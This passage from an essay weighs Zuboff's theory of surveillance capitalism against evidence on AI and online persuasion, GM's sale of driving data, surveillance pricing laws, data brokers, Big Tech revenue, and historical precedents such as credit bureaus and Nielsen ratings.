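Unlike an advertisement, a language model can write a different argument for every reader and answer objections. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

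With this personal data, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of moving someone towards its side (uncertainty range 26 to 161 per cent). Without the data, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. Human opponents showed no clear benefit from having the same data. These results suggest that personal data is important for persuasion when a machine uses it.

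*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger test, with about 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations typically moved opinions by several percentage points, and personalising them added less than one point on average. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing them to use particular strategies increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and they also got more of those claims wrong.

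This is a better guide to what personal data adds, because it compares persuasion with and without personalisation in a far larger sample. It also agrees with an earlier experiment on 8,587 people by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in which GPT-4's tailored political messages did no better overall than its generic ones. A model can make a good argument, or a bad one that sounds well informed, without knowing much about the person it is addressing.

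Personality may matter more in selling products. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports on advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. ChatGPT wrote one for each of 297 people, based on a personality test they had taken months earlier. The researchers concluded that such personalisation works, but their participants only answered a survey and did not spend their own money.

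*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of actual candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual estimate for a political advertisement. Newer models may well do better. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part and read the replies, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement.

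A chatbot that gives people reasons, even false ones, has to engage with what they think. This differs from the influence Zuboff describes, which bypasses their thinking.

### Small effects, defaults and hidden data

Zuboff could reply that small effects matter when a company reaches billions of people. Kramer and colleagues made the same point about their experiment, estimating that even its smallest effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. If Facebook had shown its 2010 voting message only to 10 million supporters of one party, a 0.39 percentage point rise in their turnout would have given that party 39,000 more votes, not counting any effect on their friends; by comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

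There is no evidence that Facebook has done this, but the possibility is a serious reason to worry. Rival campaigns can't easily answer a reminder that only one side's supporters see, as they can an advertisement. Facebook would need personal data to decide whom to remind, even if the data did nothing to make the message more persuasive. It would then have considerable power over the result of an election but almost none over any particular voter. This possibility supports Zuboff's fear for democracy much better than it supports her claim that companies can guarantee what people do.

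Design can have much larger effects than messages. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans an identity-protection plan of doubtful value. About 11 per cent accepted when given a plain choice, nearly 26 per cent when refusing was slightly awkward, and 42 per cent when refusing meant clicking through several obstructive screens. Default settings are powerful too. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine on iPhones.

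These cases show that companies can steer people, sometimes against their interests, which Doctorow's emphasis on finding receptive customers can obscure. But the obstructive screens and the default search engine were the same for everyone. Companies often find the most effective design by recording how thousands of people respond to different versions, so observing many users does help them steer behaviour, though profiling each user may add little.

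Design also seems to change habits more easily than beliefs. In one study described in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, researchers showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the platforms' usual selection. People spent much less time on both, but after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, report that people who gave up the two services before the election took less part in politics, mainly because they participated less online.

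Zuboff's supporters can also argue that outsiders see only the experiments companies allow them to see. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025) explains that researchers who buy advertisements for a test often can't assume that the platform shows the ads at random, and that they need public data or users' permission to observe what people do next. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, no major platform has admitted to a manipulation like the emotional contagion experiment since the outcry over it in 2014. Companies may have stopped running such experiments, or they may have stopped publishing them.

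Companies' secrecy about their results is a good reason for regulators to demand the data, but it isn't evidence that the results are dramatic. A company that could reliably control behaviour would want to show advertisers that it could, even while hiding it from regulators. Meta has had a strong incentive to show advertisers its best results, and the large experiment with its advertisers found nothing close to a guaranteed effect on behaviour.

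## Has the trade in predictions spread beyond advertising?

Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism is no more limited to advertising, its first large-scale use, than mass production was to cars. If she is right, companies in many other industries should by now be buying predictions of what people will do. If they aren't, her theory mostly describes advertising.

Companies outside advertising also collect a lot of personal data, but they use it in different ways. Suppose the woman with the sore knee has an app that records her runs. The app's maker could sell a health insurer an estimate of how likely she is to need an operation, which would fit Zuboff's definition of a prediction product. It could use the records itself to guess how much she would pay for a subscription, and charge her that. Or it could store them in the hope that somebody will want them later. Only the sale to the insurer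 belongs to a market in predictions, though Zuboff tends to treat all three uses as surveillance capitalism.

### Driving scores for insurers

The best-documented sale of predictions outside advertising involves General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar, which provides navigation and emergency help to drivers. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that almost every new GM car since 2015 has carried equipment that can record how people drive, and that GM sold these records, with names and addresses, to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. According to the complaint, the brokers gave each driver a score based partly on hard braking, fast acceleration and speeds above 80 miles an hour. When a driver asked for a quote, an insurer with a licence to the data could look up their record. The brokers paid GM lump sums and a share of the licence fees.

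This case fits Zuboff's definition because the score predicts future insurance claims and the brokers sold it to other businesses. The brokers did what Google does in her account, and GM supplied the raw material.

Insurers have a good reason to buy scores that predict how risky a driver is. Suppose an insurer charges every driver $1,000 a year, and careful drivers cost it an average of $700 each in claims while reckless ones cost $1,200. A rival that uses the scores to tell them apart can offer careful drivers a policy for $800 and make $100 on each. The first insurer is left with customers who cost more than they pay. The scores are valuable even if they are often wrong about individuals and don't change how anyone drives.

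Many drivers didn't know about this. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process for OnStar and its Smart Driver feature. The FTC later finalised an order that bars GM from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The order also requires GM to get drivers' express consent for twenty years, with some exceptions. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling customers, and that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 people it wasn't monitoring them.

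In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). The states say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

GM earned far less than that from the data. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) puts GM's income from the two brokers at about $20 million nationwide, or roughly $2 a driver. GM's total revenue in 2024 was $187 billion. Honda and Hyundai earned even less. US senators Wyden and Markey (2024) found that Verisk paid Honda $25,920 for data from 97,000 cars, or 26 cents a car, and Hyundai about $1 million for data from 1.7 million cars, or 61 cents a car.

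The prices may have been low partly because few insurers used the scores. The Nebraska Attorney General says Verisk sold access to nine insurers, which looked up hundreds of thousands of GM's customers, although GM had sold data on millions. Verisk closed the product in April 2024, after The New York Times wrote about it.

Some drivers probably did pay more. An expert at an insurance trade association told the senators' staff that some insurers use driving data to raise premiums as well as lower them, and Verisk's contracts did not limit insurers to using its data for discounts. But Wyden and Markey could not establish how often insurers had used Verisk's data to raise premiums without a manual search of filings in each state. A higher premium may be fair for someone who drives recklessly, but GM allegedly counted late-night driving as a sign of risk, and it is harder to justify charging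 more to a nurse who drives home carefully from a night shift.

California drivers avoided the higher premiums because the state's insurance law already barred insurers from using driving data to set rates. This bears on Zuboff's claim that governments can't cure the later harms without abolishing extraction, since a rule about how data is used prevented one of those harms. GM still sold Californians' locations without their knowledge.

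Many insurers also collect driving data themselves, through a phone app or a device in the car, and offer discounts to careful drivers. The FTC left GM's customers free to join such programmes. Zuboff includes behaviour-based insurance in her theory, but an insurer that uses a driver's data to price its own policy isn't selling a prediction.

These open programmes are also better suited to changing behaviour than scoring drivers without their knowledge. A driver has a financial reason to brake gently only if she knows that hard braking will cost her money. In Zuboff's economies of action, companies shape behaviour outside people's awareness, but an insurer that wants safer driving has to tell drivers what it is measuring.

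### Prices that depend on the shopper

Critics call it *surveillance pricing* when sellers use personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Suppose a baby thermometer costs a shop $10, and one parent would pay $30 for it while another would pay $15. With a single price, the shop does best to charge $30, sell one thermometer and make $20. If it can tell the parents apart, it can charge them $30 and $15 and make $25. The second parent now gets a thermometer, but pays the most they were willing to pay. If there were four parents like the second, though, the shop would charge everyone $15 without the data, and would use the data only to raise the first parent's price.

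In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings on this practice. The staff had examined documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that supply pricing tools or advice. According to the FTC, these companies together had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothes shops. The tools could track mouse movements and goods that shoppers left in an online basket. A pharmacy, for example, could offer a discount to people who seemed about to shop elsewhere and withhold it from regular customers, who would probably buy anyway.

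That example was hypothetical, like all the others in the findings, because the FTC had to protect the companies' trade secrets. Some of the companies objected that their tools did not set individual prices. In his dissent, Ferguson (2025), then a commissioner, argued that the FTC should have waited until its staff had established the effects on prices. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* (2025) reports that the agency closed its request for public comments after he became chairman. The findings are good evidence that shops can buy such tools, but they don't show how many people pay more because of them.

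Tests of actual prices have found differences but not always their cause. Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026) describes an investigation in which the price of a 55-inch television on the Target app was $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park. Such pricing requires the shopper's location but no profile. NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a study of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in which the price of an identical item from one store varied by as much as 23 per cent between people shopping at the same moment. Personal data could explain this, but so could an experiment that uses no information about shoppers and assigns prices at random to learn how much demand falls when they rise.

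A shop that uses personal data usually does so to set its own prices, and it makes its money by selling goods rather than predictions about its customers. The company that supplies the software comes closer to Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism, especially if it tells the shop which customers are unlikely to compare prices. But a shop that runs its own sales records through software it has bought is doing its own forecasting, as it does when it decides how much stock to order.

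Lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. New York's disclosure law, in effect since November 2025, requires businesses to tell shoppers when they use personal data to set prices. In June 2026 the state legislature passed a ban, the One Fair Price Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). By August, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had enacted laws of their own, and legislators nationwide had introduced more than 100 bills that year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

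These laws differ. Maryland's applies to food retailers and delivery services, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), while Connecticut's combines a similar ban with a duty to disclose personalised pricing. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that New Jersey added a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels. A shelf label shows every shopper the same price, so the freeze does more to limit rapid price changes than personalised pricing.

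Seattle became the first American city to ban surveillance pricing in October 2026, and New York's city council approved a ban in November by 44 votes to 5. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York could fine companies up to $1,000 per violation, but that its bill exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes if they are transparent. This distinction may be hard to enforce, because charging one customer $10 and another $8 has the same effect as charging both $10 and sending one a $2 coupon.

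### Data brokers

Data brokers gather records about people who usually aren't their customers and sell them to other businesses. More than 575 have registered in California, and Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) notes that GM is on the state's register. Some brokers sell predictions, such as driving scores, much as credit bureaus rated borrowers long before the internet. Others sell names, addresses or locations and leave any prediction to the buyer.

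Selling the records themselves is almost the opposite of what Google does in Zuboff's account, since Google keeps its data. It can also be worse for privacy, because a buyer can copy the data and pass it on. GM misinformed 370,000 drivers and later removed them from Smart Driver, but it allegedly left their old records with the brokers and insurers.

GM also tried to sell driving data outside insurance. In 2018 it bought 35 per cent of Wejo, a British company, for $25 million and agreed to supply data from 2.6 million vehicles, according to the Nebraska Attorney General. Wejo could license the data to any kind of business. It had a target of at least $3 million a month in licence revenue, owed GM 70 per cent of this, and had to make up any shortfall. From late 2022 GM also supplied records of which radio stations people listened to. Wejo declared bankruptcy in May 2023.

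There is still some demand for such data despite one company's failure. GM signed a new contract with Jacobs Engineering in January 2024, but it covered data without drivers' names, for use in Jacobs's own products and for licensing to others. Data like this can be useful to a business without leading to a prediction about a person. For example, an engineer who wants to know where traffic slows down needs records from many cars but doesn't need to predict what any one driver will do.

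### Visits from Pokémon Go players

Pokémon Go is one of Zuboff's main examples of how the trade in predictions spread from the internet to physical places. Niantic, the game's maker, collected players' locations, and businesses such as McDonald's in Japan paid to have their sites appear in the game as places to visit. Zuboff points out that these sponsors paid for each visit, much as Google's advertisers pay for each click.

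This comparison suggests that sponsored locations were another form of advertising. McDonald's paid for visits, and Niantic didn't need to predict which players were hungry, because it could show the same restaurant to everyone nearby. The game did change where people walked, as Zuboff says, but players could see the restaurant on the map and decide whether to go. As with clicks, some of the visits would have happened anyway.

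Niantic made most of its money from players, who bought virtual items to use in Pokémon Go. It therefore depended on them as paying customers, a relationship Zuboff says surveillance capitalists no longer need. In 2025 it sold its games business, including Pokémon Go, to the games company Scopely for $3.5 billion.

### Thermostats and speakers

Google bought Nest, which makes the thermostat in Zuboff's opening example, for $3.2 billion in 2014. Nest's visible income has come from selling devices and subscriptions for storing camera video. In 2019 Google promised to keep camera video and home sensor readings separate from advertising, but it could still use what people said to its voice assistant to choose ads.

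Nest also has an arrangement with electricity companies that resembles Zuboff's economies of action more closely than Pokémon Go does. On hot afternoons, when air conditioning use is high, an electricity company can have Nest turn it down in participating homes. Controlling the air conditioning is more reliable for the company than forecasting its use. But the customers have agreed to this in return for a reward, and they can turn the air conditioning back up. The arrangement shows that businesses will pay to control demand and that they can buy this control openly.

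Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is a better test of whether data from the home can support a business. Zuboff expected Amazon to use what it learned about people's habits to make predictions it could sell to cleaners, plumbers and restaurants. Amazon put the assistant into hundreds of millions of devices, often sold at low prices, and hoped to earn the money back later. But its devices division, which also makes Kindles and Fire TV sticks, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2024.

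Amazon uses some Alexa requests, such as orders for paper towels, to choose advertisements, but the revenue hasn't come close to covering the division's losses. People mostly asked Alexa for the weather, music and kitchen timers. In 2025 Amazon introduced a more capable version, Alexa+, at $19.99 a month or as part of Prime membership. Amazon looks more like a company searching for paying customers than one with a profitable supply of behavioural surplus. The microphones still raise serious privacy concerns, because a recording from someone's kitchen is just as intimate whether or not Amazon can make money from it.

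### Where the largest companies' money comes from

If predictions had become a general product, the companies with the most data should be selling them to many kinds of customer. Their 2025 annual results show that they still earn large sums from advertising.

| Company | Total revenue | Advertising | Main other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $295 billion (73%) | Cloud computing, $59 billion; subscriptions, apps and devices, $48 billion |
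| Meta | $201 billion | $196 billion (98%) | Headsets, smart glasses and business messaging, about $5 billion |
| Amazon | $717 billion | $69 billion (10%) | Cloud computing, $129 billion; most of the rest from shopping |

Meta remains almost entirely an advertising company. Alphabet has moved further from advertising, which brought in about 99 per cent of Google's revenue in 2004, but its newer customers pay mainly for computing power, storage, phones and YouTube without advertisements, rather than predictions. Some businesses use Google's cloud to predict what their own customers will do, and Zuboff could call this supplying the means of production. But Google is renting out machines to these businesses, which usually bring their own data.

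Amazon has moved in the other direction, from retail into advertising. Its advertising business barely existed when Zuboff began writing about surveillance capitalism, and it now earns more than Google did from all its advertising in 2015. Much of this money comes from sellers who pay to appear higher in Amazon's search results. The trade in predictions has therefore spread to a very large retailer, but as the kind of search auction that Google started with.

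Zuboff could reply that companies hide these trades, so published accounts will miss many of them. GM sold driving data for years before most of its customers found out, and there may well be other such cases. Secrecy does less to explain the low prices in the known cases. Meta earned about $55 in advertising revenue in 2025 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users, while GM got about $2 a driver from the brokers over several years. Meta knows more about its users than GM knows about its drivers, but it also has their attention for part of every day and space to show them advertisements. Carmakers had intimate data but no such space to sell, and they earned very little from the data alone.

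## Was commercial surveillance already a familiar part of capitalism?

American companies have compiled files on strangers and sold judgments about them since the 1840s, long before data brokers scored GM's drivers. Historians of business think Zuboff is wrong to call the practice unprecedented. Lauer and Lipartito (2021) make this case in *Surveillance Capitalism in America*, a collection of essays on subjects from slave plantations to internet cookies. In his essay on Zuboff, Lipartito writes that there was "never a moment that capitalism was not surveillant."

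### Watching workers

The earliest examples involve the surveillance of labor. In Lauer and Lipartito's volume, Caitlin Rosenthal and Cameron Black describe how managers and watchmen tracked enslaved people on plantations in the British West Indies. In the American South, many cotton planters weighed what each enslaved person picked every day, wrote the weights in account books, and used them to decide how much to demand and whom to whip. In the 1880s Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, began timing factory workers with a stopwatch. He divided a job into movements, worked out how long each should take, and paid a higher rate to workers who met the target. After the Second World War, companies gave office staff personality tests to see who would fit in.

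Planters and Taylor's employers recorded behaviour, estimated what a person could do and intervened until they did it, much as companies do in Zuboff's economies of action. They had far more control than Facebook has over its users, since an overseer could beat people and a foreman could sack them. But they sold cotton and steel, and nobody bought their records. These cases are therefore precedents for controlling behaviour, but not for selling predictions of it.

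Some critics think the workplace matters more than this distinction. Lipartito (2025), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Future of Work*, argues that the objection to surveillance is less about technology than about the power it gives to whoever holds the tools. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that Zuboff worries more about people as shoppers than as workers because she idealises pre-Google capitalism. Its example is Go365, a health app that West Virginia planned to impose on its teachers before their 2018 strike. Teachers who earned fewer than 3,000 points a year for exercise and other good behaviour would have paid $25 a month and higher insurance deductibles. The criticism is fair to Zuboff's 2019 book but less fair to her career as a whole, which began with a study of how managers could use computers to watch their staff.

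Other essays in the volume describe companies that did sell what they knew. Richard Popp shows that mail-order firms were selling lists of their subscribers in the late nineteenth century. But the collection also covers hotel staff who spied on guests and Pinkerton detectives who helped employers fight unions. In a review titled *Surveillance Capitalism in America ed. by Josh Lauer and Kenneth Lipartito*, the historian Nikita Shepard finds the essays "more suggestive than definitive" and notes that Sarah Igo, a historian of privacy, warns in the book's afterword against stretching the concept too far. If the term covers every business that watched somebody, "surveillance capitalism" means little more than "capitalism". Businesses whose product was information about people are a better test of Zuboff's claim.

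### A credit bureau's files

In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York merchant, founded the first American credit bureau. Wholesalers in the city were selling on credit to shopkeepers hundreds of miles away whom they had never met. Tappan's local correspondents reported on the shopkeepers' business, family and habits. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers, which merchants and bankers paid to consult. Lipartito (2010), in *The Economy of Surveillance*, gives "drunk and of no account" as a typical negative entry.

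Some early credit reports contained predictions. In BackStory's *Segment from Keeping Tabs*, the historian Scott Sandage reads reports from the 1850s on a Virginia landowner who drank and gambled. The correspondent was sure the man would go bankrupt and seemed annoyed that he hadn't. In July 1857 he conceded that the man could still pay his debts, but advised creditors to collect before he failed. Credit agencies later reduced such judgments to codes. A Press Herald article on the history of business surveillance describes rating books that sorted tens of thousands of people, with A1 for the best reputations.

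The people recorded in the agencies' ledgers raised objections similar to Zuboff's. Lipartito quotes a merchants' magazine that warned its readers in 1853 that the agencies held pages about them "without your knowledge or your consent". Some people sued for libel. Flandreau (2014), in *The Untold History of Transparency*, explains that American judges protected the agencies by treating them as having a duty to report, so a merchant had to prove that a false statement was also malicious. According to Lipartito, a court ruled in 1896 that compiled information belonged to the seller, not to the people it described. In *The goal is to automate us*, Zuboff compares Google's claim to its users' experience with Columbus's claim to the Caribbean islands for Spain. Google's claim was less new than this comparison suggests, because American law had already favoured the compilers of such files for a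 century.

In the twentieth century the bureaus moved on to ordinary shoppers. By the 1930s there were hundreds of bureaus, and some of the largest, in New York and Boston, had files on more than a million people. They got their information from shops, employers, landlords, courts and the police. A shop recorded what a customer owed in order to collect the debt. When the shop passed that record on, the bureau used it for a second purpose that had nothing to do with serving the customer, which is very close to what Zuboff means by behavioural surplus.

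Until the 1970s, investigators also asked landlords whether young men with long hair drank or took drugs, and asked neighbours about women who had male visitors. New laws on fair credit and cheaper computers then pushed the bureaus towards payment records and statistics. In 1989 Fair Isaac, which specialised in such statistics, introduced a general credit score calculated from the bureaus' files. Lenders buy the score, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their payments. It meets Zuboff's definition of a prediction product, and it was introduced twelve years before the date she gives for Google's invention of surveillance capitalism. The bureaus were soon also selling marketers predictions of people's interests and commercial value, according to Financial History (2017).

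The bureaus' customers were businesses. Josh Lauer, who wrote a history of the industry, explains in an interview by Webb-Orenstein (2017), in *Democratizing Credit*, that someone angry with one bureau cannot take their data to another. In this respect credit bureaus gave people less choice than Google does, since anyone can use a different search engine.

Zuboff can fairly say that online tracking hides more than the credit bureaus did. Lauer writes in Financial History that until the late 1960s most Americans knew that lenders examined their lives when they asked for credit, and wanted the goods more than privacy. They chose to apply and could guess roughly what the bureau was looking for, whereas someone who searches online for a cure for knee pain has not asked anybody to assess her.

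### Counting listeners and viewers

Broadcasters, unlike shopkeepers, couldn't see their audience. From 1930, researchers telephoned American homes to ask which radio programmes people had heard. In 1942 the market-research company A. C. Nielsen began a national service using the Audimeter, a device attached to a household's radio that recorded on a moving tape, minute by minute, when the radio was on and where its dial was set. Nielsen later did the same for television, and sold the results to networks, advertisers and advertising agencies.

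The families in Nielsen's television sample had agreed to be measured and received a small payment. In the 1970s the national sample contained about 1,200 of the roughly 70 million American homes with a television, so each one represented nearly 60,000. The meter could not detect whether anyone was in the room, and Nielsen relied on written diaries to learn who was watching. Nielsen was interested in each family only as part of the total.

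The totals still greatly influenced what people saw. In 1971 the network CBS cancelled several popular comedies about country life, including *The Beverly Hillbillies*, largely because their viewers were older and more rural than advertisers wanted. CBS used data about its audience to attract a different one, but the change took months and every household in the country got the same new schedule.

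Television advertising was closer to a real futures market than Google's auction is, because networks sold airtime months ahead and eventually began to guarantee the size of the audience. If a network promised an advertiser 10 million viewers and delivered 8 million, it owed the advertiser free advertisements to make up the difference.

Google combined selling advertising with measuring it, two jobs that broadcasting kept apart. A network sold advertisers access to an audience and Nielsen counted that audience, so advertisers got their figure from a company that did not profit from a larger one. Google sells the advertising space, records what people do when they see the advertisement, and reports the result to the advertiser.

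### Theories before Zuboff's

In 1977, the Canadian communication scholar Dallas Smythe argued in *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism* that a commercial broadcaster's real product is its audience. He compared programmes to the free lunch that a bar puts out to bring in drinkers. In his account, advertisers buy audiences of a predictable size and type who will pay attention at a predictable time. He also thought that viewers did unpaid work for advertisers by learning which brands to buy.

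Zuboff rejects the idea that people are the product, but Smythe had already recognized that advertisers want a reliable audience and that viewers aren't the broadcaster's customers. He wrote less about files on individuals because television hardly used them in 1977.

Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, wrote about those files in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993). The title refers to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Gandy described how companies and governments identify people, sort them into classes and assess what each class is worth to them. A bank might then send its best offers to one neighbourhood and none to another. He feared most for poor and Black Americans, whom such systems would treat as bad risks or worthless customers.

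The history of credit gives Gandy a lot of support. Lipartito points out that when lenders stopped asking about race, they kept using addresses, incomes and past borrowing, which reflected decades of discrimination and made the bias harder to find. Gandy mainly fears that companies will serve some people and turn others away, rather than manipulate everyone, as Zuboff mainly fears. Companies can sort people this way with only a rough prediction, without controlling what anyone thinks.

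Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, came closest to Zuboff's account of how companies get their data. In articles from 2007 onward, he used the term *digital enclosure* for a space in which everything people do produces information for the space's owner. One of his examples was a plan by Google and the internet provider EarthLink to give San Francisco free wireless access, funded by location-based advertising. Andrejevic compared this with the enclosure of the English commons, because people who depend on a company's network to communicate have to accept its monitoring. Zuboff made a very similar comparison eight years later.

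Lipartito reports that scholars in surveillance studies, the field that grew up around such work, complain that Zuboff relies on the field without properly engaging with it. Lipartito cites a 2019 review by Blayne Haggart, a Canadian political scientist. Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is more generous in *Digital powers*. He thinks Zuboff's book "unifies" long-standing concerns and connects well with existing research, but he faults it for ignoring how willingly people share their data.

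Both judgments can be right. None of Smythe, Gandy and Andrejevic described the whole sequence from a search log to a prediction, a sale and an attempt to change behaviour, and none reached nearly as many readers as Zuboff. But a reader who knows only Zuboff's book will overestimate how much of it is new, and may miss Gandy's point about discrimination, which is better supported by evidence than the claim that companies can control what people do.

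### Old and new practices compared

One way to tell a change of degree from a change of kind is to ask whether an older company could have done the same thing with more money and staff. The table applies this test to credit bureaus, broadcasting and the largest internet companies.

| | Credit bureaus | Radio and television ratings | Google and Meta | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over a million files in some city bureaus by the 1930s, mostly on debts, work and character | About 1,200 homes in the 1970s | Billions of people and many parts of their lives | Degree |
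| Cost per record | An investigator's or clerk's time, until computers | A meter and a payment to the family | Almost nothing online | Degree |
| Speed | Days or weeks, later seconds | Weeks, later overnight | A fraction of a second | Degree |
| Automation | Little before the 1970s, then computer files and scores | Meters recorded, but people chose the programmes and advertisements | Software records, predicts and chooses the advertisement | Degree since the 1970s |
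| Target | The individual | The group | Both | Kind for broadcasting, none for credit |
| Feedback from prediction to action | A lender grants or refuses a loan | A network changes its schedule | Software acts, measures the response and adjusts | Kind |
| Is the watched person the customer? | No | No | Mostly no | None |

The fall in cost is the hardest to judge. If an investigator could write ten reports a day, recording a billion searches would keep 400,000 investigators busy for a year. Lipartito argues that companies have been finding cheaper ways to watch people for 150 years, with filing cabinets and standard forms as well as computers, and that digital technology is "not fundamentally out of trend". The cost itself does follow that trend, but once it fell far enough, it was worth recording things that nobody would have paid to know before. A lender might send an investigator to look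 into someone who wanted to borrow $10,000, but no shop would have sent one to find out whether a woman had a sore knee so that it could sell her a pair of shoes.

The last line of the table is the most damaging to Zuboff's argument. She treats the separation between users and customers as a break with Ford's capitalism. But American radio listeners in the 1930s weren't the stations' customers, and people with files at credit bureaus weren't the bureaus' customers. Ford's way of doing business existed alongside these others, so the comparison shows a difference between industries as much as between periods.

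Feedback is the part of surveillance capitalism most likely to be new, although it has precedents too. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), the American copywriter Claude Hopkins explained how to put a different code on each advertisement's coupons, count the coupons that came back, and drop the advertisements that did badly. Credit scores also change behaviour. Lipartito (2025), in *Surveillance Capitalism: Origins, History, Consequences*, notes that people check their scores and follow advice on how to raise them, becoming less risky and more predictable.

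In each of these cases, though, a person had to read the results and decide what to do next. Hopkins had to wait for the post, and then ran the winning advertisement for every reader of the magazine. Facebook's software can show different people different advertisements, record who responds, and change what it shows the next person without anyone at Facebook making a decision. Hopkins could not have done this even with more copywriters and postage.

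### Zuboff's answer

Zuboff identifies the same break with the past. She answers the charge that all this is old by saying that advertisers always tried to shape behaviour, but never had an automated system that could do it continuously. She describes an "always-on" architecture of connected devices that records movements, conversations and facial expressions as well as clicks. In Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she gives the example of breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea that secretly report to health insurers how much patients use them. An insurer in 1930 could send an investigator to ask about an applicant's health, but couldn't monitor the applicant every night.

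Zuboff also says, in an interview for CoinDesk's *Radical Indifference*, that companies once chose where to advertise according to their brand's values, but Google persuaded them to give up that choice and let it place ads according to predicted clicks. This is a real change from television, where a soap company picked the programme, but much less of one from mail order, where sellers had long used responses to earlier mailings to decide who got the next catalogue.

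Zuboff appears to have published no direct reply to Lauer, Lipartito or the other historians. Her general warning that people mistake new things for old ones predates their book and doesn't deal with the credit bureaus.

Lipartito suggests why Zuboff sees a break where historians see a trend. In *The Support Economy*, she and Maxmin had imagined a family, the Aceros, whose personal "advocate" pays their bills, tracks their deliveries and rebooks their cancelled flights. To make such help affordable, a shared digital platform would record every transaction and payment under the individual's name. The system would have needed much of the data that Google and Amazon later collected, but was supposed to use it for the family's benefit. On Lipartito's reading, Zuboff had expected capitalism to enter a kinder stage, so she saw what came instead as a perversion. This may explain her anger, but it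 doesn't show that she is wrong about the automated system.

A bigger difficulty is that her answer fits badly with her insistence that surveillance capitalism is an economic logic and not a technology. The automated loop is the strongest candidate for a new part of the business, but it is a technology. The economic part is collecting records that people made for another purpose, turning them into a prediction and selling it to a business the person has never dealt with, which credit bureaus were doing before Google existed. Zuboff can reply that companies built the loop because it made that trade more profitable. If so, an old way of making money led companies to build a new technology, and she still has to show that the technology changed how they make money.

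## Is it a new form of capitalism, or ordinary capital, rent and monopoly?

Credit bureaus already traded in personal information in the nineteenth century, but that trade could still have grown into a new kind of capitalism if the pursuit of behavioural data now determined how companies invest, compete and grow. Zuboff thinks it does. Her critics offer three other explanations of the same companies. Morozov thinks they seek profit, as companies always have, and collect data when doing so is profitable. A number of writers, many of them Marxists, think they make their money from *rent*, which is income from controlling access to something scarce. Doctorow thinks they mistreat people because they are monopolies and can get away with it.

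These explanations overlap, since a monopolist is also a capitalist and usually collects rent, but they lead to different predictions. If Zuboff is right, companies should keep extracting data even when other businesses look more promising, whereas Morozov's account implies that they should lose interest in surveillance as soon as something else pays better. If Google's advertising revenue is rent, the company could stop profiling people and still charge advertisers for reaching them. If Doctorow is right, companies with strong competitors should spy less.

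### A successor to General Motors

Zuboff writes that Google invented surveillance capitalism much as General Motors invented managerial capitalism a century earlier. Lipartito points out that her stages of capitalism owe less to Marx than to Alfred Chandler, a historian at Harvard Business School. Chandler argued that railways and mass production made nineteenth-century companies too complicated for the families that owned them to run. Salaried managers took over and made many decisions that companies had previously left to the market, such as where their supplies came from. Companies organised this way produced more cheaply and grew larger than the rest.

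Zuboff argues that under new, digital conditions, companies must extract data and predict behaviour to succeed. She accepts that they still compete and seek profit, as older companies did. But she thinks surveillance capitalism also has its own laws, under which producing goods and services now serves the modification of behaviour.

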